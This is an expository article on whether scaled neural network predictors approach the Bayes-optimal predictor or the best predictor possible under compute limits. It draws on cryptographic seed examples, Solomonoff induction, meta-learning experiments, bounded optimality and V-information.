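# Bayes-optimal and compute-bounded prediction as the limit that scaled neural networks approach

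## Predicting with and without a limit on computation

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a source of data makes the best predictions on average that the observations allow, with no limit on computation. For some data, these predictions take more calculation than any machine could finish. Researchers often describe neural networks trained on prediction as approaching this optimum as they grow, but the networks may instead approach the best prediction possible within their limit on computation. The difference matters for a good deal of theory, because many proofs about ideal predictors and agents assume unlimited computation.

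### Log loss, entropy and excess loss

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin as next-token predictors. A token is a word, part of a word or some other small unit of data. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix what it computes, so as to raise the probability of the tokens that did follow in the training data. A next-token predictor $q$ also assigns a probability to every complete text, by multiplication:

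$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The usual score for a prediction is log loss. If a predictor gave probability $q(x)$ to the outcome $x$ that occurred, its loss is $\log_2 1/q(x)$ bits. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A compression program built on the predictor can store the outcome in about as many bits as the loss.

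Suppose the outcomes come from a true distribution $p$. The entropy of $p$, written $H(p)$, is the average loss of a predictor that uses $p$ itself. For any other predictor $q$, multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

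The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$. It is never negative because the logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log_2 (q/p)$ under $p$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, which is at most $\log_2 1 = 0$. Expected log loss therefore equals entropy plus an excess loss that is zero only when $q$ matches $p$. For example, a coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss. A predictor that always gives even odds has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss, an excess of 0.189 bits.

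*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models of particle collisions, applies this identity to next-token training. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use it to compare two models, showing that the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from the data. This form is the practical one because nobody knows the entropy of English text. We can still tell which of two language models has less excess loss, even though we can't determine the amount for either from its training curve.

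### Scaling, and what entropy leaves out

Scaling a network means training a larger version with more parameters and usually more data, which takes more computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the common estimate that training $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. As $N$ and $D$ rise, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve that flattens towards a floor. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives such a curve under assumptions about the correlations in the data, and identifies the floor with the entropy of the output given the input. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) also separates out a floor, the "Bayes risk", which is the assumed limit of the loss for infinite data and parameters.

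For some data, trained networks come close to Bayes-optimal prediction. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) tested a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, on artificial records of buy and sell orders. On one source simple enough for the Bayes-optimal prediction to be calculated exactly, the transformer's loss was 1.3379 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 0.11% above the optimal 1.3365. A simple model based on counts of short token sequences had a loss of 1.575. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a sufficiently expressive model that minimises log loss over a range of sources behaves as a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of the predictions that fit each source. This result depends heavily on the model being expressive enough and on the minimisation succeeding.

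Entropy does not depend on running time. The product of two primes determines those primes, so the entropy of the factors given the product is zero (once a convention fixes their order), however long it takes to find them. Under Majumdar's definition, the ceiling for this task is therefore perfect reliability. That is a correct upper bound, but it forecasts where a network's loss will settle only if the network can do the factoring.

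Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the input. If a procedure takes $n^3$ steps, doubling the length of the input multiplies the time by eight. Trying every string of $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps, so each extra bit doubles the time.

Modern cryptography depends on that contrast. A cipher uses a key, which is a secret string of bits, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled ciphertext. Anyone with the key can reverse this quickly, but doing so without the key should be infeasible. A hash function has no key and turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. A good hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that looks random. It is secure if no efficient test can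 tell its output from true coin flips. A cipher can serve as a generator. The numerical software JAX, as Finzi and colleagues describe, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

### Records stretched from a 128-bit seed

This section uses the example of a dataset of 1,024-bit records throughout. To make each record, a program draws a fresh random 128-bit seed and expands it to 1,024 bits with a secure pseudorandom generator. The predictor has the generator's code and lacks only the seed.

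An unbounded predictor can run the generator on all $2^{128}$ seeds, discard each seed whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far, and predict the next bit from the remaining seeds. At first the remaining seeds split almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the next bit, so each bit adds about 1 bit of loss and eliminates about half of them. After roughly 128 bits one seed remains, and the predictor incurs no loss on the rest of the record. The total loss is about 128 bits because each record has probability $2^{-128}$, ignoring the negligible chance that two seeds give the same record.

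No physical predictor can do this. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ seeds, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to test them all. Cryptographers believe that there is no useful shortcut. If so, every feasible predictor does about as well as one that gives even odds on every bit, which has a loss of 1,024 bits per record. Of that loss, 896 bits are excess, even though a laptop can produce millions of such records.

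The figure of 1,024 depends on the existence of secure generators, which is believed but not proved. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator is formally secure, the best polynomial-time model needs nearly as many bits to encode its output as the output contains, although the true entropy is only the length of the seed. Their theorem concerns seeds of growing length, so it does not guarantee this result for any particular generator with a 128-bit seed.

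A sequence can look random to the eye and still be predictable. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, a fast and insecure family that supplies the default random numbers in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The transformers learned to continue the sequences, even those from generators whose multiplier and increment had not appeared in training. The number of outputs they needed as input to exceed 90% accuracy grew only as the square root of the generator's modulus, the number that sets its range.

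Even well-studied cryptography can turn out weaker than experts thought. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the companies said that the findings don't affect the American standards for post-quantum encryption. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, have always existed. Likewise, if someone found a fast attack on the example's generator, the estimate of the best feasible loss would change, but the loss itself would have been below 1,024 bits all along.

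### From "Simulators" to prime factors

The question of what a predictor becomes in the limit took its present form in two online essays. In one of them, *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described the objective of training on text as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference". Given the start of a text, the ideal predictor weights each process that could have written it by how common that process is in the training data and how well it fits the words so far, then predicts from the weighted mixture. This minimizes expected log loss because, by the identity above, expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. janus argued that if loss kept falling, a model would have to learn every pattern recorded in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. The essay explicitly set aside the question of whether current methods can approach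 that limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human. He was answering the common view that a network trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could easily pick the primes and multiply them, but a predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. A list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, poses the same problem. If the plaintext came first, the predictor would only have to compute the hash. Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though the difference is smaller. A scientific paper reports results that its authors learned by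 running an experiment, and the predictor has to anticipate them. An essay may have taken days to write, while the network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each word.

Cao and Vempala formalize the factoring case. Predicting one token at a time and generating whole documents are equivalent when computation is unlimited, but not when it is limited. An efficient program can generate sentences that state the prime factors of large numbers, but if factoring is intractable, as is usually assumed, no efficient next-token predictor can complete them. In everyday language, too, being better at prediction doesn't mean being better at writing. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token than GPT-2-large, a model that is small by present standards and writes far worse than they do.

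All this refutes the view that imitation caps a model at human ability. The replies to Yudkowsky concentrated on a separate question, which is how far training gets towards the optimum. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a model would become far smarter than a human in the limit, but thought the difficulty of the task was uninformative about a system nowhere near that limit. His analogy was rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking RSA. A player who ignores the ciphertext wins a third of the time, and it would be odd to credit that player with skill at a very hard game. The same applies to a predictor that has a loss of 1,024 bits on the records above.

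Another commenter pointed out that people also pursue unattainable objectives. Some try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn little about them by knowing that a perfect forecast would be superhuman. On this view, we should instead ask how a system uses limited computation to reduce its errors. Christiano also expected AI to transform society well before the limit, when much of a model's ability might come from copying useful steps of human reasoning. We can't tell whether this is so from the loss function alone.

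### Three optima

Some theorems about optimal agents concern calibration, the property that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Others state that an agent which succeeds at enough tasks must contain a model of its environment, or that an agent whose choices nobody can exploit must act as if it maximised some consistent measure of value. These results apply to real networks only if networks approach the optimum that the proofs assume, or if the proofs still hold for a different optimum. There are three candidates for the optimum that networks approach.

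The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss given the data distribution (or a prior over distributions) and the observations, with no limit on computation. The compute-bounded optimum is the lowest-loss predictor among those that respect a stated limit on running time, size or depth. The reachable optimum is the best predictor that a given training method finds within its budget. It can be worse than the compute-bounded optimum, because a good network may exist without any practical way to find it. Cao and Vempala raise this possibility for their setting, and Finzi and colleagues note that their definitions could be restricted to models that a given optimisation procedure can reach.

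A small change to the example shows the difference between the last two. Suppose each record begins with its own serial number, followed by 1,024 bits that a cipher generates from that number using one secret 128-bit key shared by the whole dataset. A short, fast program containing the key predicts all 1,024 bits perfectly, so the compute-bounded optimum has zero loss on them. A training method that starts without the key would have to recover it from the records or find another way to predict the bits, and either would break the cipher.

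| Data, per 1,024 bits | Bayes-optimal predictor | Compute-bounded optimum | Reachable optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four | 831 | 831 | 831 |
| Fresh 128-bit seed for each record | 128 | about 1,024 | about 1,024 |
| One secret key for all records | 0, after the first record | 0 | about 1,024 |

The entries for seeds and keys assume secure cryptography and a limit on computation that some machine could meet. If the limit were high enough to allow a search through $2^{128}$ seeds, the compute-bounded optimum for the fresh-seed records would drop to 128 bits. A claim about what networks approach "in the limit" of scale can therefore be true of unlimited growth without being true of any network that anyone could build.

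## Bayes-optimal prediction and why it is often out of reach

If we know the distribution $p$ that produces the data, the Bayes-optimal predictor is $p$ itself. After the tokens $x_{1:t}$ (short for $x_1,\dots,x_t$), it gives each possible next token its conditional probability $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$. More often we know only a set of candidate sources. Suppose that candidate $\theta$ has prior probability $w(\theta)$ and gives a sequence $x$ the probability $P_\theta(x)$. The Bayes-optimal predictor is then a Bayesian mixture:

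$$\xi(x)=\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,P_\theta(x),\qquad \xi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_\theta w(\theta\mid x_{1:t})\,P_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}).$$

The weight $w(\theta\mid x_{1:t})$ is the posterior probability of $\theta$, which depends on the prior probability of $\theta$ and on how well $\theta$ fits the tokens so far. If we draw a candidate from the prior and then a sequence from that candidate, the sequence has distribution $\xi$, so a prior over distributions amounts to a single known distribution over sequences.

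### A mixture of two coins

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests transformers on sources that include a coin of unknown bias. The coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Heads are four times as likely under the 80% bias as under the 20% bias, and the reverse is true for tails, so after $h$ heads and $s$ tails the odds in favour of the 80% bias are $4^{h-s}$ to 1.

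| Tosses so far | Posterior probability of the 80% bias | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| HH | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| HHH | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| HHT | 0.8 | 0.68 |

A predictor given the true bias would do better at first, but its total advantage can never exceed 1 bit, however many tosses follow. The mixture contains the true coin with weight 1/2, so $\xi(x)\ge \tfrac12 P_\theta(x)$ for every sequence $x$, and taking logarithms gives the 1-bit bound. In general, if the true distribution $P_\theta$ has weight $w(\theta)$ in the mixture, the mixture's extra loss is at most $\log_2 1/w(\theta)$ bits.

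If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the mixture becomes an integral with a simple solution, and the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. There is a similarly simple formula for Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the last few. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the Bayes-optimal predictor for chains with a standard (Dirichlet) prior counts what followed the current context earlier in the sequence and adds a constant to each count. These mixtures take little compute because a few counts hold all the relevant information about the past.

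### Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture whose candidates are all computer programs. Fix a universal machine $U$, which can run any program. Solomonoff's prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$. This is the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when fair coin flips supply its program. Short programs get most of the weight. Given $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the mixture in a slightly different way, as a weighted sum over an enumeration of all the probability distributions that a program can approximate from below.

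The guarantee for this predictor follows from the argument about the coins. Let $\mu$ be the true source and $K(\mu)$ its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The mixture contains $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so its total expected log loss is at most

$$K(\mu)+\text{the entropy of the data},$$

up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound of this form for predicting labels from inputs, without assuming that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the more familiar version in terms of squared errors:

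$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The left side adds up errors over an infinite sequence, but the right side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

Suppose the 1,024-bit records come from a 10,000-bit program that draws a fresh 128-bit seed for each record and runs the generator on it. Solomonoff's predictor would have a loss of about 128 bits per record, plus at most about 10,000 bits over the entire dataset. Over a million records, that extra loss averages at most about 0.01 bits per record. The bound doesn't count the computation needed to find the generator and the seeds.

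No algorithm can calculate $M$ exactly. Among the programs that have printed nothing after a billion steps, some will eventually print $x$ and others will run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish them. We can run more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that print $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but we never know how far below $M(x)$ it still is.

No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's on every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof. Take any computable predictor that guesses the next bit, and write a program that repeatedly runs it on the sequence so far and prints the opposite of its guess. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Solomonoff's mixture would learn the sequence. Whenever it gives more than half its weight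 to the wrong bit, the error eliminates more than half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors cannot exceed the program's length in bits. The proof also applies to predictors that output probabilities, because the program can print whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability.

Computable functions can approximate $M$ ever more closely, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) emphasises, but the guarantee for $M$ doesn't carry over to any of these approximations. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of $M$'s optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey, traces this conflict between computability and optimality to Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and questions whether Solomonoff's predictor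 is a useful ideal for machine learning at all. Limiting the running time of the programs makes the mixture computable but weakens the guarantee.

### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg also asked how much a computable predictor can achieve if it only has to learn simple sequences. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Legg proved that any predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$.

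The proof uses the same contrary program. For any predictor $p$, there is a sequence that $p$ never learns, with complexity at most $K(p)+c$ for a constant $c$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this sequence must have complexity above $n$, so $K(p)>n-c$. The theorem holds even for a predictor with unlimited time, memory and data, so the obstacle is the amount of information the predictor itself must contain.

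The bound is nearly tight. Legg constructs a predictor of complexity about $n+2\log_2 n$ by building in one number, the count $h$ of programs up to $n$ bits long that generate infinite sequences. To predict bit $k+1$, the predictor runs all programs up to $n$ bits long in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits, then uses the next bit from one that matches the data so far. Once $k$ is large enough, only programs that generate infinite sequences can print $k+1$ bits. The construction proves that such a predictor exists but gives no general way to find $h$.

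A neural network with fixed weights is a computable predictor, and its complexity can't be much larger than the number of bits in its weights and code. Every such network therefore fails on some sequence that is not much more complex than the network. Making the network larger can raise the complexity at which such failures must occur, but can't eliminate them. The theorem has little bearing on ordinary text, however, because the proof constructs its sequence by running the network and contradicting its predictions.

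### Computable but intractable

The search through $2^{128}$ seeds would eventually finish, so the Bayes-optimal predictor for those records is computable but intractable. The same is true of the optimal predictors for many less contrived sources.

In a standard result from 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of random variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few others, and inference means calculating the probability of one variable given observed values of some others. A method that was efficient for every network would also efficiently solve problems such as satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of a formula's true/false variables makes it true. No efficient algorithm for satisfiability is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

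Inference is at least this hard because a network can encode a formula. Let $n$ fair coin flips set the formula's variables, and add further variables to the network that evaluate it. The probability that the formula is true is then the number of satisfying settings divided by $2^n$, which is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Simulating the coin flips quickly gives a rough estimate of how often the formula is true, but conditional probabilities are harder to approximate. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate them with a guaranteed error below 1/2, which is the largest error a predictor can make if it always answers 1/2.

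Suppose we could efficiently estimate, with an error below 1/2, the probability that the first variable of a satisfiable formula is true, given that the formula is true. An estimate above 1/2 would mean that the real probability is above zero, so at least one solution has that variable true. An estimate of 1/2 or less would mean that at least one solution has it false. We could set the variable to that value and repeat the process for the remaining variables to find a solution. A sequence predictor has to estimate these probabilities if a document states that a formula is true and then lists the values of its variables.

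NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If satisfiability is as hard as experts believe, no efficient inference method works for every Bayesian network, but inference is easy in many networks used in practice. The seed example involves a stronger claim, that inference is infeasible on typical records.

A mixture without a convenient formula may still be easy to approximate. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), the next token depends on one of several earlier tokens, chosen at random with unknown weights. Computing the Bayes-optimal prediction requires an integral over those weights that has no closed form, but numerical integration can approximate it when there are only a few weights.

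### Why training should lead to the mixture

The case for the Bayesian mixture as the limit of training rests on a calculation that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out for networks that train on many tasks. Each training sequence comes from a fresh candidate $\theta$, drawn from the prior. If the network gives sequence $x$ the probability $q(x)$, its expected loss is

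$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x P_\theta(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}=\sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}.$$

The right side is the entropy of $\xi$ plus the KL divergence from $\xi$ to $q$, so it is lowest when $q=\xi$. The network doesn't need a list of the candidates, and nobody has to calculate a posterior. The training program only has to sample a candidate and then a sequence from it, which is often easy even when inference is hard. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortised inference, because training does the work of the Bayesian update in advance.

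The calculation doesn't guarantee that a network can represent the mixture or that training will find the right weights. The calculation applies fully to the records with fresh seeds, even though no feasible network comes close to the minimum on them.

### Trained networks and known mixtures

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses from coins with random biases. The Bayes-optimal prediction is tractable here because it depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far. When plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

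*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks, in which an agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, which lasted 20 steps. For the prediction tasks they chose conjugate priors, which keep the same mathematical form after each update, so the optimal predictor again needs to track only a few numbers. For the bandits, a known method (Gittins indices) gives the optimal choice in polynomial time. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. Their internal states were less compact, probably because they kept details that the optimal predictor can discard, such as the order of tosses.

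Grau-Moya and colleagues used a much larger set of candidates. Each of their binary sources follows a tree that determines how many of the previous bits, up to 24, affect the next one. The number of possible trees has about three million digits, but an algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact mixture without listing them. At each node it averages the case where the tree stops with the case where it branches, and reuses the results for the branches. On 256-bit sequences, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a type of recurrent network) matched this optimum, while smaller models had higher losses. On 1,024-bit sequences, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed.

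More recent experiments measure the remaining gap more precisely. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a transformer of 2.7 million parameters on sequences from hidden Markov models. These sources move at random between five hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from that of the exact posterior by an average of 0.000075 bits on 20-step sequences, the length used in training, and by 0.029 bits on 50-step sequences. The optimum was tractable because each sequence began with its source's transition and emission probabilities, so only the current state was unknown. Without this information, the direct calculation would involve $5^{20}$ (about 95 trillion) paths through the hidden states.

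Architecture made a large difference in these tests. Among models of similar size, the error was 0.049 bits for a transformer, 0.024 for Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and 0.411 for an LSTM, although the LSTM did nearly as well as the others on a simpler task of eliminating possibilities. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) combined two and then three families of regression problems, chosen so that the exact mixture could still be computed, and found that a transformer's predictions stayed close to it.

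In the experiments of Feder and Urbanke, the network has to infer structure that is not visible in the tokens. In the hardest case, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. The assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact Bayesian mixture can still be computed because the chains' probabilities integrate out in closed form, which leaves a finite sum over assignments. After 1,024 tokens, this mixture does 0.0378 bits per token worse than a predictor that knows the source. By the same measure, two-layer transformers did 0.143 and 0.134 bits worse, slightly worse than even a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.0402 and 0.0397.

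Feder and Urbanke also used the mixture to forecast how trained transformers would respond to unfamiliar conditions:

| Test | Bayesian mixture | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved over 256 tosses by a prior of two biases instead of all biases | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra bits per token after a random relabelling of the symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Bits gained per token by using the order of earlier tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

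The relabelling test is especially informative because the Bayesian mixture is no longer optimal there, and the transformer makes nearly the same mistake, which raises its loss. But Feder and Urbanke caution that equal losses don't prove that a network computes a posterior internally. Their models have at most 26 million parameters, and their sources have at most 64 symbols. They expect the correspondence to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, which may well be true of internet text.

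All these comparisons need an optimum that researchers can calculate or closely approximate. On such tasks, the compute-bounded optimum is close to the Bayes-optimal predictor if the network is large enough to carry out the shortcut. We therefore can't infer from a match which of the two a network would approach on tasks where they differ.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs, the setting closest to Solomonoff's. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. These limits make the mixture computable in principle, but it is still intractable, so they compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. They calculated this bound from a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. Every type of network had a lower loss than the bound, and larger networks generally did better. Because the bound is loose, the comparison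 doesn't show how far the networks were from the optimum.

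## Definitions of the best predictor under a compute limit

The properties of the best predictor under a compute limit depend on how we define that limit. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proposed several definitions, some for agents that act and some for predictors. A predictor is an agent whose only action is to output probabilities, and the best one has the lowest log loss.

### The best program for a given machine

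*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its observations, no matter how much computation it would take to find that action. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began deliberating, but possibly far too late to use it. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time in the game first.

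An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best computations to perform before each decision. But choosing them also takes computation, and deciding how long to reason is often harder than the original decision. The fourth standard, bounded optimality, avoids this regress by optimising over whole programs. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the finite set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is

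$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Perfect rationality takes the maximum over all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on $M$ can compute in time. Under bounded optimality, a slow program loses utility because it acts late. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters, but nobody knows which.

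In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program runs the first rule if the deadline is always 4 seconds, and the third if it is always 8 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the first 10 seconds, an optimal program runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, for an expected value of 0.25. Running the 5-second rule alone does equally well, so the optimum isn't unique. In a model of a mail-sorting machine whose rules are neural networks of different sizes, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

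Exact optimality can depend on trivial details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare sorting algorithms. A program $l$ has this property if

$$\exists k,n_0\;\forall l',\,n>n_0:\quad V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}),$$

where $V^*$ is the lowest value over environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. One program can even have this property for every deadline at once. It runs programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in turn. The next deadline on the list is less than twice the real one, and finishing every program up to that point takes less than twice as long again, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for the waste.

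The definition is useful only if the factor $k$ is modest. The average-case version has no $n_0$, and an exhaustive search through 128-bit seeds would satisfy it with $k$ around $2^{128}$.

### Restricting the class of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes some side information $x$, or nothing ($\varnothing$), and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the outcome $y$. A technical condition ensures that a predictor can always ignore $x$. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest expected log loss within the set, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is the reduction in loss that $x$ makes possible:

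$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{f[x](y)}\Big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, these are the ordinary entropy and mutual information. A smaller set gives an entropy at least as high, and the excess loss of the compute-bounded optimum is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X)$. The definition uses an infimum (inf) because a set may have no best member, only members whose losses approach a limit.

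Suppose we generate each 1,024-bit record from a fresh seed and split it into two halves, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain the predictors that some real machine could run. For an unbounded predictor, the second half has an entropy of about 128 bits, and either the first half or the seed removes all of it, so each has about 128 bits of ordinary mutual information with the second half. For predictors in $\mathcal{V}$, the second half has an entropy of about 512 bits if the generator is secure. The first half then provides almost no usable information about it, while the seed provides about 512 bits, four times the mutual information.

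Computation can create usable information. Processing data never increases its ordinary mutual information with another variable, but decrypting a message can raise its $\mathcal{V}$-information about the sender's plans from almost nothing to a large amount. Xu and colleagues also note that $\mathcal{V}$-information depends on which variable is being predicted from which. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, so a compute-limited predictor can predict its output from its input far better than its input from its output.

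The definition also works for much simpler restrictions. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the $\mathcal{V}$-information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which can be negative when a model predicts an example better without the input.

$\mathcal{V}$-information is fairly easy to estimate from data, unlike ordinary mutual information. If the log probabilities are bounded and $\mathcal{V}$ isn't too rich, the error of an estimate from $N$ samples typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. This guarantee assumes that we can find the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ for the sample. In practice, researchers train a network by gradient descent, and if training misses that predictor, their estimate reflects the best one that training can reach.

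### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

We sometimes have all the information needed to answer a question but not enough time to calculate the answer. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of betting on whether 7614829, the number on a passing car's licence plate, is prime. About 6% of numbers around that size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to between a fifth and a quarter. That is a reasonable estimate for someone doing mental arithmetic, although the number is not prime, since it equals $271\times28{,}099$.

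To define such estimates in general, let $\mathcal{D}^k$ be a distribution over questions of size $k$, and let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$ (for example, 1 for yes and 0 for no). A polynomial-time algorithm $P$ is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time algorithm $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k).$$

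The error term $\varepsilon$ must belong to a chosen class of small functions. In one strict version, $\varepsilon$ must shrink faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$.

The seed records show why an error term is useful. A predictor could do slightly better than even odds on every bit by testing a billion seeds against the first 200 bits. If it found the right seed, it would save about 800 bits on the rest of the record, but its average saving would be only about $2\times10^{-27}$ bits per record. Without an error term, the optimum would be a program that uses all its spare time on this search.

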